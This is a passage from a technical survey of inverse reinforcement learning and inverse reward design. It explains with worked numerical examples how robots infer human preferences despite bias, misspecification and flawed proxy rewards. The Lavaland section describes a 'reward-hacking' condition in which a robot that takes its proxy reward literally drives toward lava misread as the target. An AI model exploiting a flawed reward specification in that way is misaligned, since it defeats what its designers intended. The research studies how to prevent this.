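Ana's attempts to find out whether the café is open are also evidence of what she wants. If she thinks it is as likely to be open as closed and coffee is worth 5 to her, setting out without checking is worth 0.5 on average. If a phone call reduces her reward by 0.1, calling first is worth 1.4. The call would be pointless if she didn't want coffee, so it suggests that she does, even if she then learns that the café is closed and stays at home. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic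 Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) discusses how to test whether an agent's decisions are consistent with maximising utility when the agent also chooses what to observe.

### The same problem in economics

Economists have worked on inferring preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They mainly want to predict how people would respond to policies that nobody has tried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Gillingham and colleagues (2022), who estimated Danish car owners' preferences from choices made under a very high tax on new cars, then used those preferences to predict the effects of a lower tax.

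Under standard assumptions, the economists' models use the same formula for choice probabilities as the Boltzmann model, but they explain the randomness differently. They assume that people always choose what is best for them, and that their choices look random because the analyst doesn't know everything they know. On the 12% of mornings when Ana crosses the carpet, the Boltzmann model treats her choice as a mistake, while an economist would assume she had a reason. Her choices alone can't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters to a robot deciding whether to stop her.

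Rawat and Rust calculate that, with 10 states and 5 actions, an analyst who knew nothing in advance would have to learn 541 numbers: the discount factor, the rewards and the transition probabilities the person believes in. A complete description of the person's policy provides only 40 numbers.

Economists usually close most of this gap by assuming *rational expectations*, that is, that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened. If the discount factor and the reward of one action in each state are also known, the policy determines all the other rewards exactly. But the rational expectations assumption fails for Ana at the closed café. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the environment, implicitly make the same assumption.

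The analyst can also assume the rewards are known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe how Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) did this for professional tennis players. Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then inferred how the server believes the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. They concluded that the players' poor choices came from distorted beliefs. This inference is plausible because a server's goal is clear, but it also required restrictions on the form the beliefs could take. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on cases where the goal is also unknown and the analyst must tell whether someone chose badly because of a false belief or because they couldn't work out the best choice.

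## When the person errs in ways the model leaves out

On Sundays Ana sets out for a salad bar. The shortest way there passes a doughnut shop, and she usually goes in and has a doughnut instead. A robot that allows only for random mistakes will conclude that she wanted the doughnut all along, because in the Boltzmann model the option a person chooses most often is the one she values most.

Ana may instead give too much weight to the present. The discount factor γ shrinks a reward by the same fraction for every step of delay, but many experiments suggest that people discount *hyperbolically*. A reward d steps away then counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its size, a fraction that falls steeply at first and then levels off. Let k be 1. A doughnut gives Ana a reward of 10 when she eats it and −8 one step later, when she regrets it. A salad gives her 6 at both steps.

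| | Doughnut | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| Without discounting | 2 | 12 |
| From home (doughnut shop 4 steps away, salad bar 6) | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| From the door of the doughnut shop (salad bar 2 steps away) | 6 | 3.5 |

At home she prefers the salad, so she sets off for it. At the shop door the doughnut is immediate but the regret counts for only half, so her preference reverses. With β = 1 she has the doughnut on 92% of Sundays. A robot whose model leaves out this bias infers that a doughnut is worth 2.5 more to her than a salad, when it is worth 10 less, and becomes more certain of this wrong estimate the longer it watches her.

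The figure of 10 is based on the assumption that Ana's undiscounted total measures what she really wants. One could argue that her preferences at the shop door count as much as her preferences at home. The robot can't settle this from her behaviour, so it needs one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

Evans and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning with this bias. A *naive* person expects her future self to keep her present preferences, so she takes the short route past the shop and gives in. A *sophisticated* person knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In one of their simulations, someone ate at a doughnut shop in two episodes and at a vegetarian café in a third. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts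 and could explain the café visit only as noise.

A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, but three meals are little evidence. In a separate experiment, Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations of the naive and sophisticated routes. People gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the naive route and to avoiding temptation for the sophisticated one. They had already seen the walker go to the café twice, which made a simple liking for doughnuts less plausible.

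### Knowing the bias is not always enough

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 beforehand, so a naive person joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

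Even a robot that knows Ana is naive, knows k and β, and has unlimited data can't rule out a reward function that gives 14 for joining, −46 for exercising, 30 for the benefits and −30 for going home after joining. As under the original reward function, the plan is worth 1 beforehand (14 − 23 + 10), and after joining, exercising is worse than going home by 1. But without discounting, joining and exercising is worth 13 under the original and −2 under the alternative, so the robot would recommend the gym under the original and advise against it under the alternative.

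A person's discounting over the first step may differ from the robot's. Skalse and Abate proved that when it does, in nearly all environments that end after a limited number of steps, any true reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in the person but has different optimal policies for the robot. To choose between them, the robot needs evidence other than the person's behaviour in that environment.

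### Which wrong assumptions do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what a robot learns when it assumes one rule for how rewards produce behaviour and the person follows another. They assumed that the robot has unlimited data and may pick any reward function that fits the behaviour exactly under its assumed rule. An error in the rule is harmless if every such reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. A stricter test also requires each of these reward functions to rank all other policies correctly.

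| What the robot assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana always chooses perfectly | None | None |
| Ana is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Ana follows the soft model of maximum causal entropy | A wrong noise level, and others with no simple description | A wrong noise level |

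The robot can therefore use the Boltzmann model to identify the best choice whatever pattern Ana's mistakes follow, as long as she makes the best choice more often than any other in every situation. She doesn't do this at the doughnut shop, so the robot gets her preference backwards.

In the earlier example with two brands of coffee, a wrong β misled the robot only because the robot couldn't rescale the rewards, which the theorem assumes it can do.

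Errors about the discount factor or the transition function are not harmless by either test. Potential shaping, for example, cancels out at only one discount factor. If the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and Ana's is 0.95, the robot can't tell apart some reward functions under which she would act differently. With large enough potentials, this can happen for any two different discount factors, however close.

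*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example for the transition function. On a slippery grid, someone who tries to step right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Both average 1 for trying to go right on the slippery grid, but they are exact opposites on a grid where every step is straight.

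Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the model's discount factor or transition function is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

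As before, this is a worst case, and a small error stays small if the robot knows that Ana minds only steps and spills. Suppose it assumes she spills on 11% of carpet steps when the true rate is 10%. It will estimate θ at about 18 instead of 20, but because its grip is steadier than Ana's, it will still correctly choose the carpet. Skalse and Abate agree that narrowing the candidate reward functions in this way could avoid the problem, but the true one has to be among those that remain.

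### When small errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a better model of the person always leads to a better estimate of the reward. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

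Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any recording, they can construct a driver who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is the one this driver was most likely to take. The construction changes the driver's behaviour only by adding narrow spikes in probability density at the recorded angles. These spikes contain almost no probability, so the divergence from the model stays tiny, but a robot whose model included them would infer very different parameters from the same recording. Hong and colleagues consider such a driver unlikely in practice.

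Their positive result requires the probabilities of actions to be *strongly log-concave* in the parameters. Roughly, as a parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when the reward for chocolate goes up. Under this condition,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

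The divergence is averaged over the states the person visits, and c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve as θ changes.

Suppose the robot knows that θ is between 0 and 20 and watches Ana choose between the hall and the carpet. At β = 1, c is about 0.0042. If θ is 20, the model predicts that she takes the hall 88% of the time, but she takes it only 85% of the time because of something the model leaves out. The divergence also happens to be about 0.0042, so the squared error is at most about 2 and the error at most about 1.4. With a long record, the robot estimates θ at 18.7, an error of 1.3. If θ could be as high as 100, c would be almost zero and the bound would be useless, because someone with a θ of 90 and someone with a θ of 100 both take the hall almost every time.

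Hong and colleagues tested several simulated biases in grid worlds and the Lunar Lander game, and also used demonstrations from real people. Small divergences between the assumed model and the person's behaviour did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This is encouraging for models that are nearly right, but in the doughnut shop the model is far off. An unbiased Boltzmann-rational person who valued the salad 10 more than the doughnut would almost never have the doughnut, yet Ana has it on 92% of Sundays.

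The two groups reach different conclusions mainly because they start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one set of parameters, which excludes ambiguities like the one in the slippery grid. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds in practice. They also object to measuring distance between parameters, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

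That objection applies when the person is nearly indifferent. If brand A is worth 0.01 more to Ana than brand B, she takes it 50.25% of the time at β = 1, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. A tiny error in the observed frequencies can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen in any model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward. However, they measure the distance between rewards relative to what is at stake, so the robot's ranking in this example counts as completely wrong even though Ana loses only 0.01.

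### Missing options and missing rewards

The robot can also be wrong about which options Ana was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studied these errors and found that they can sometimes be catastrophic.

Suppose the robot doesn't know about the wet paint in the hall and is deciding between a θ of 5 and a θ of 20. Each crossing of the carpet with a full cup favours 5 by about 6 to 1, and after five days of decorating the odds are about 8,700 to 1. Extra noise in the model would slow this down but not stop it. The robot has to find out which routes were open, from its own sensors or by asking.

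The true reward function may also be missing from the robot's candidates. Suppose a cat sleeps on the carpet on half of all mornings, and on those mornings Ana always walks round through the hall to avoid waking it. The robot's candidates account only for steps and spills. When her cup is empty, spills don't matter, so every candidate θ predicts that she will cross the carpet 88% of the time. She actually crosses it 44% of the time. The robot can't correct this prediction by shifting its belief among the candidates, because they all make the same one.

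In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a remedy for robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections. The robot estimates β together with θ, and lowers β when no candidate explains the behaviour well, so it learns little about θ from that behaviour. In Ana's case, her choices with an empty cup give an estimate of β close to zero. A crossing with a full cup would favour a θ of 5 over a θ of 20 by 6 to 1 at β = 1, but by only 1.2 to 1 at β = 0.1.

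This needs no new kind of data, but the record must include choices that none of the candidates can explain. If Ana's cup were always full, the cat would raise her use of the hall only from 88% to 94%. A θ of about 24 would fit those choices perfectly, and β would stay high. Even when β falls, the robot can't tell whether Ana is careless or cares about something it hasn't thought of. It would have to ask her, or look for a new feature that predicts when she avoids the carpet.

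### Learning how people err

A person's errors can be useful if the robot knows exactly how she errs. Suppose another branch of the doughnut shop is three steps from Ana's home, in the opposite direction from the salad bar. A doughnut there is worth 0.9 to her when she sets out. She heads for the salad bar anyway, then gives in at the doughnut shop on the way. If the robot knows her discounting and what doughnuts are worth to her, and treats these choices as deliberate, it can infer limits on the salad's value. Assuming the salad's two rewards are equal, their total must be more than about 7, or she would have gone to the nearer branch, and less than about 21, or she would have resisted. Someone without the bias would have gone to the salad bar, which would show only that a salad is worth more than 2.

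Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared different kinds of irrationality in random MDPs and a driving environment. Some made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier, as long as the robot modelled the correct kind. They then had the robot assume a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10, whatever the person's actual irrationality. This harmed reward inference far more than any of the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one grid world, a person who could look at most four steps ahead went to a small reward because a larger one was beyond that range. The robot inferred that the small reward was nearly as good as the large one.

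To use this approach, the robot needs to know the type of bias and how strong it is. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. One of their algorithms trains a neural network on tasks with known rewards to predict people's policies from those rewards. The network contains a planning procedure, which training can bring closer to the way people actually plan. For a new person, the algorithm adjusts the reward until the network's output matches what that person does. Skalse and Abate report that the experiments revealed significant practical difficulties, and nobody has extended the method beyond small problems whose states can be listed in a table.

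Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the model of the person altogether. They train one network, f, to summarise a set of recorded trajectories, and another, g, to predict the reward of any state s from that summary:

minimise the average of (g(s, f(trajectories)) − R(s))²

The training data consist of many tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and the known rewards of some states, whether or not the person visited them. If the data included many people who keep giving in to doughnuts but are known to prefer salad, the networks could learn to interpret Ana's lunches correctly without anyone describing hyperbolic discounting.

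Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, no other method can do better on average than theirs. On the benchmark from Shah's 2019 paper, their method performed close to the maximum. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor.

The guarantee holds only if new people behave like those in the training data. Someone also has to know the true rewards for the training tasks, which are easy to know in a game but hard to know when a person is choosing lunch. If Ana is patient in games but impulsive around doughnuts, a robot trained on her games will misinterpret what she chooses for lunch.

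### People who are still learning

The methods so far assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. Someone who has just moved to a new town may eat at bad restaurants for weeks while learning which ones are good. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person when it sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed them.

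They first assume only that her average loss per choice, compared with always making the best one, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn what is best for her by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. The total loss from these predictions exceeds her own by at most a small constant. But no method can reliably learn how much better one option is than another. For example, if someone ends up always eating at the same restaurant, the observer can't tell whether the second-best is nearly as good or terrible.

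They also consider a Boltzmann-rational learner whose estimates of her rewards gradually become accurate. She keeps making mistakes, but makes them less often when the difference in reward is larger, so the observer can infer her rewards from how often she has chosen each option so far. Suppose Ana tries two brands of coffee equally often for 20 days, then discovers that A is worth 2 more to her than B. The gap inferred from her overall frequencies is about 1.7 after 200 days and about 1.96 after 2,000, because the early experiments make up a shrinking share of her choices.

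The observer needs a long record of Ana's choices and the value of β, but it doesn't need to know the rewards for other tasks. It also needs a fixed total for the rewards, because choices reveal only the differences between them. Finally, it has to assume that Ana is learning, though she may go past the doughnut shop every Sunday for years without getting better at resisting.

### Limits on error instead of a model of error

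The feasible reward sets of Kim and colleagues require no model of how people err, only an upper limit on how much each person loses by erring. When Ana has the doughnut on 92% of Sundays, she loses 9.2 per lunch on average. If the limit is 10, the robot can infer that a salad is worth at most about 11 more to her than a doughnut. It can't tell which she prefers, but it hasn't concluded anything false.

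Suppose her sister has the same tastes, eats salad on 95% of Sundays and loses at most 0.5 per lunch on average. The robot can now infer that a salad is worth between 0.5 less and 10 more than a doughnut. Kim and colleagues proved that a new person always narrows the set if she does enough things that nobody has done before and her limit is low enough. They also constructed data on which their method comes arbitrarily close to the right set, while two common alternatives keep a fixed error: a maximum-entropy method with a separate β for each person, and a method that learns from a ranking of the demonstrators.

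The method depends on limits that are high enough. If someone assumed that Ana loses at most 1 per lunch, the robot would exclude her true reward function, and the remaining candidates would all assign salad too low a value. The method therefore also needs reliable limits and, preferably, data from a variety of people who want the same thing.

### How far ahead people look

People also vary in how far ahead they plan, even within one task. A pedestrian may think several moves ahead on an empty street and only one or two when a car is approaching. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built this variation into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Their method learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate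 for everything beyond. Another network sets each policy's weight from the current state, so as to predict people's actions as well as possible.

They tested it on 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. On road layouts and traffic scenarios not used in training, it correctly predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for the standard adversarial method. Measures based on the inferred planning depth also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsiveness.

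Better predictions don't show that the inferred reward is closer to what people want. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what this person values. In the road experiments, the reward function was consistent with the one the standard method learned, so the improvement seems to come mostly from a better description of how people plan. The method doesn't require known rewards, but it needs recordings of many attempts at the same task, and researchers have to choose the possible planning depths in advance.

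## Inverse reward design: reading a written reward function as evidence

If Ana writes a reward function and forgets the carpet, a robot that takes the function literally will act as if the carpet doesn't matter. A robot can instead treat the function as evidence and infer what she could have wanted, given that she wrote it for the situations she had in mind.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. This works well in her tests, but the robot then goes somewhere with lava. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

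In Alice's tests, a reward function with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote, so the robot has no reason to think she meant one rather than the other.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto defined the *reward design problem* in 2009. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, it has four parts:

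- the true reward function, which only the designer knows
- a training environment M̃, which is an MDP without a reward function
- the set of proxy reward functions that the designer could write
- an agent model, which gives the probability that the robot follows each trajectory in M̃ when it has a particular proxy

The designer tries to pick the proxy that makes the robot earn the most true reward in M̃. Singh and his colleagues studied robots with limited abilities, which sometimes do better with a proxy than with the true reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the designer has limited abilities, and that the proxy differs from the true reward function because she makes mistakes.

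*Inverse reward design* starts from the proxy reward function the designer wrote. The robot knows the training environment, the set of possible proxies and the agent model, and has to infer the true reward function.

Both reward functions are weighted sums of features, as in maximum-entropy inference. The true weights are w* and the proxy's weights are w̃. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of the robot's behaviour when it follows the proxy in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is then

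P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w* · φ̃)

This is the Boltzmann model again, with proxies as the options. The product w* · φ̃ is the true reward the robot earns in training when it follows the proxy, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. The proxy's own weights affect this probability only through the behaviour they produce.

Suppose Alice tests her robot in a garden with a short route of three steps, two of them on grass, and a long route of five steps on dirt. Each step lowers the reward by 1. She can write a penalty of 0, 2, 4 or 6 for each step on grass, and she writes 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the robot always take the best route under the proxy. It then takes the short route if she writes 0 and the long route if she writes anything else. At β = 1:

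| True penalty for a step on grass | True reward of the short route | True reward of the long route | Probability that Alice writes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −5 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −9 | −5 | 0.33 |
| 6 | −15 | −5 | 0.33 |

Her proxy is evidence for a true penalty of 3 over one of 0, by about 3.4 to 1, but it doesn't help the robot choose between 3 and 6. If she had written a penalty of 4 or 6 instead of 2, the robot would have drawn the same conclusions, because the proxy would have sent it down the same route.

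### The normalising constant

To infer the true weights, the robot applies Bayes' rule to every candidate w:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β × w · φ̃ᵢ)

The sum runs over every proxy i that the designer could have written, and φ̃ᵢ gives the average feature counts that proxy i produces in training. In Alice's garden, the long route is worth −5 whatever the true penalty is, so exp(β × w · φ̃) is the same for every candidate and all the information comes from Z(w). If the true penalty were 0, Alice could have written a proxy that earned −3, which would make Z(w) larger and her actual choice less likely.

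Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare reading a written reward function as evidence to how people understand language. We interpret words by considering what else the speaker could have said. If someone tells us that some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

Z(w) is hard to compute because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every possible proxy, and there are infinitely many proxies if the weights can be any real numbers. The robot can't leave Z(w) out either, because, unlike the total that PolicyWalk avoids computing, Z(w) is different for each candidate and doesn't cancel when the robot compares two of them.

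One approximation is to sample a limited number of proxies and add up their terms:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β × w · φ_w) + Σ exp(β × w · φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the vector of feature counts for the i-th sampled proxy, and φ_w is the vector of feature counts that the robot would produce if it followed the candidate w. (The published formula lacks the exponential in the term for w, apparently by mistake.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including the term for w improved the results. Without it, a candidate under which all the sampled proxies do badly would get too small a constant and therefore too high a probability.

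The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over the trajectories ξ that the robot could follow in training:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β

This turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the proxy, then infers a reward function as if it had observed β demonstrations of that behaviour. β is larger when the robot assumes the designer is better at writing reward functions.

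In Alice's garden, this approximation favours a penalty of 3 over one of 0 by 8.2 to 1, compared with 3.4 to 1 for the exact calculation. Three of the four possible proxies lead to the long route, so a careless designer would often choose one of them by accident. The exact calculation accounts for this, but the approximation counts only routes.

### Planning with an uncertain reward

In Alice's tests, no trajectory touches lava, so the weight for lava is multiplied by zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). Seeing the proxy therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava, even if the proxy contains an explicit weight for it, because that weight had no effect in training.

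Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to three values for the true weight of a lava cell, −10, 0 and +10. It finds a shortcut that saves 2 points but crosses one lava cell.

| True weight of lava | Value of the shortcut compared with the long way |
|---|---|
| −10 | −8 |
| 0 | +2 |
| +10 | +12 |
| Average | +2 |

A robot that maximises its expected reward takes the shortcut. Ramachandran and Amir showed that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward function. Lava has a weight of 0 in that average, so the robot acts as if lava were harmless, even though it has inferred that it knows nothing about lava.

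Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. It draws a set of weights from the posterior and picks the trajectory that does best under the least favourable of them:

choose ξ to maximise min w · φ(ξ), with the minimum over all sampled w

The shortcut's worst case is −8, so the robot takes the long way. But it would do the same if the unfamiliar cell contained a pot of gold that Alice would have loved, since it has no evidence about gold either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that the robot should use its posterior to decide when to ask the designer a question.

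A more cautious version takes the minimum separately at each step of the trajectory, so different steps can have different worst-case weights. This version avoided the unfamiliar terrain much more reliably, probably because the robot has only a limited number of samples. Suppose there are two unfamiliar kinds of terrain, and in each sample each kind has an independent one-in-three chance of a weight of −10. On average, only one sample in nine gives both kinds that weight. A robot that takes the minimum at each step doesn't need such a sample, because the two weights of −10 can come from different samples.

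### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Adding a constant to the value of every trajectory makes no difference to a robot that maximises expected reward. It can change the choice of a robot that plans for the worst case, if the constant is different for each candidate reward function. Suppose the robot has to choose between actions A and B, and two reward functions are possible:

| | A | B | Worst-case choice |
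|---|---|---|---|
| Original values: first reward function | 6 | 1 | |
| Original values: second reward function | 2 | 3 | A (worst case 2, against 1) |
| Values relative to B: first reward function | 5 | 0 | |
| Values relative to B: second reward function | −1 | 0 | B (worst case 0, against −1) |

The difference between A and B under each reward function is the same as before, but the robot's choice has changed. Adding a constant to the features can change the choice because each reward function multiplies that constant by different weights. The features' zero point is usually arbitrary, so it shouldn't affect what the robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the inference itself doesn't have this problem. Such a shift in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged, because it multiplies exp(β × w · φ̃) and Z(w) by the same factor.

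The planner therefore needs a reference point that has the same value under every candidate. In the lava example, we used the long way round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three general options:

- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **The average feature counts from training.** The robot tries to behave as it would have done in training.
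- **The other trajectories available.** The robot subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(w · φ(ξ)) over all trajectories, which controls for how much reward the environment offers under each w.

The training feature counts worked best as the reference point in their preliminary tests. They think this is because the test environments were much like the training environment apart from the lava, so the robot could usually find a trajectory similar to those from training. In a very different environment, another reference point might work better. The worst-case regret that Lazzati and Metelli use also avoids the problem, since it compares each action with the best one under the same reward function. In the table, it favours A wherever the zero is set.

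### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared how often the robot entered at least one lava cell when it took the proxy literally and when it planned for the worst case using each of the two approximations to Z(w).

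In the *side-effect* condition, the robot could recognise every kind of terrain, including lava, and its proxy reward function had random weights. Lava was missing from the training map, so the proxy's weight for lava was meaningless.

The *reward-hacking* condition gave the robot two sensors. In training, both identified dirt, grass and the target correctly. In the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the proxy literally could head for the lava as if it were the target. The other robots inferred that Alice could just as well have meant either sensor's readings, so they preferred a target on which both sensors agreed.

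In both conditions, inverse reward design led the robot into lava less often than taking the proxy literally did.

The *latent-terrain* conditions were more realistic, because the robot had no feature that identified lava. It saw only a list of 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a different distribution for each kind of terrain. The designer wanted to give the target a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. She could implement these rewards either by fitting a linear function of the 50 numbers to 1,000 labelled examples, or by training a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attaching the rewards to the labels.

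Inverse reward design did about as well with the linear function as in the simpler conditions, but every method did much worse with the classifier. Because the classifier was trained without examples of lava, it had to label lava as something else, and it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell on the map as a target. Its labels also made the inference harder, because the robot had to find a linear function of the original numbers that matched behaviour based on those labels.

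These results show that the robot can avoid something it has no name for, as long as the unfamiliar thing looks different in features the robot can use. But the experiments counted only visits to lava, so a robot that never moved would score perfectly, and they don't show how much reward the robot gave up by avoiding unfamiliar things. The proxies also came from a program, not people, so the experiments don't test whether real designers make the kinds of mistake the model assumes.

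### Asking the designer

A finished proxy is evidence only of what the designer considers best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the flight she likes best, a non-stop one for $7. Because it has picked the right flight, she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. On the next trip, the program buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

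Ordinary inverse reward design would infer only that the $7 flight was the best one available. Mindermann and colleagues have the program ask Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would make the program buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but she prefers the daytime flight. If the two flights are otherwise alike, avoiding an overnight flight must be worth more than $2 to her.

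The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r)

H is entropy, and the average is over the reward functions r that the program considers possible. The first term is high when the program can't predict her answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty about her answer that would remain even given her true reward function. Subtracting it stops the program from asking questions that she would answer almost at random.

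With small questions, the program can learn how Alice ranks reward functions that are far from the best. If there are five proxies and she always chooses perfectly, a single choice among all five has only five outcomes, while a series of choices between two at a time can distinguish all 120 possible rankings. Small questions also make Z(w) easy to compute, because the sum runs only over the proxies in the question.

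Mindermann and colleagues also designed *feature queries*, in which the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the program fixes the others. She could set them with sliders and watch how the behaviour changes.

They tested these methods on simulated flight shopping and on a grid with 20 hot and cold objects, and measured regret in 100 new environments. Large questions were better at first, but after as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions gave lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing questions by information gain improved the results further.

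The program could also infer a quadratic reward function, with hundreds of interactions between features, from questions about linear ones only. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward function was linear, its uncertainty became low but its regret was still high.

In all these tests, a program answered the questions, using the same model and the same β that the inference assumed. Real designers may find the questions confusing or answer them inconsistently. The method also can't learn about a feature missing from training. It could ask Alice about overnight flights because the training flights included some. But without lava in the training map, no choice between reward functions would provide any information about lava. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new training environments to fill such gaps.

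### A separate reward function for each environment

Designers usually test a reward function in several environments and adjust it until it works in all of them. This can be frustrating, because a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and combine them afterwards:

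P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × Π P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ)

Each factor is the likelihood from inverse reward design for one proxy w̃ᵢ in its own environment M̃ᵢ. Multiplying the factors assumes that the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent, given the true reward function.

Suppose Alice writes a penalty of 20 for each step on grass in her first garden, which sends the robot down the long route. In a second garden, where the long route takes nine steps instead of five, she writes a penalty of 0, and the robot crosses the grass. If both routes were the ones she wanted, the first proxy implies that the true penalty is above 1 and the second that it is below 3. The two proxies are therefore compatible, but using their average of 10 would send the robot the wrong way in the second garden.

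Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people who designed reward functions for a grid world and 60 who did so for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants set the weights with sliders, and each tried both designing one reward function for all the environments and designing a separate one for each. Designing separate functions took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also lowered the robot's regret in new environments by 69.8%.

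Part of this improvement could have come from treating proxies as evidence rather than from designing them separately. Ratner and colleagues checked this by applying inverse reward design to the single reward functions too. This lowered regret in the grid world, but regret was still significantly higher than with separate design.

Separate design had smaller benefits in further studies that varied the difficulty and number of environments, taking 25.7% less time and producing 43.6% less regret. It helped most clearly when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. Both methods were easy with only two kinds. With all five, the designer still had to consider every trade-off at once, so dividing up the work didn't help. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was consistently lower.

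To compare the results with a known reward function, the researchers showed participants the trajectory that the robot should follow. Unlike the participants, Alice would have to work out what she wants, and she might forget the same thing in every environment.

### Where the inference goes wrong

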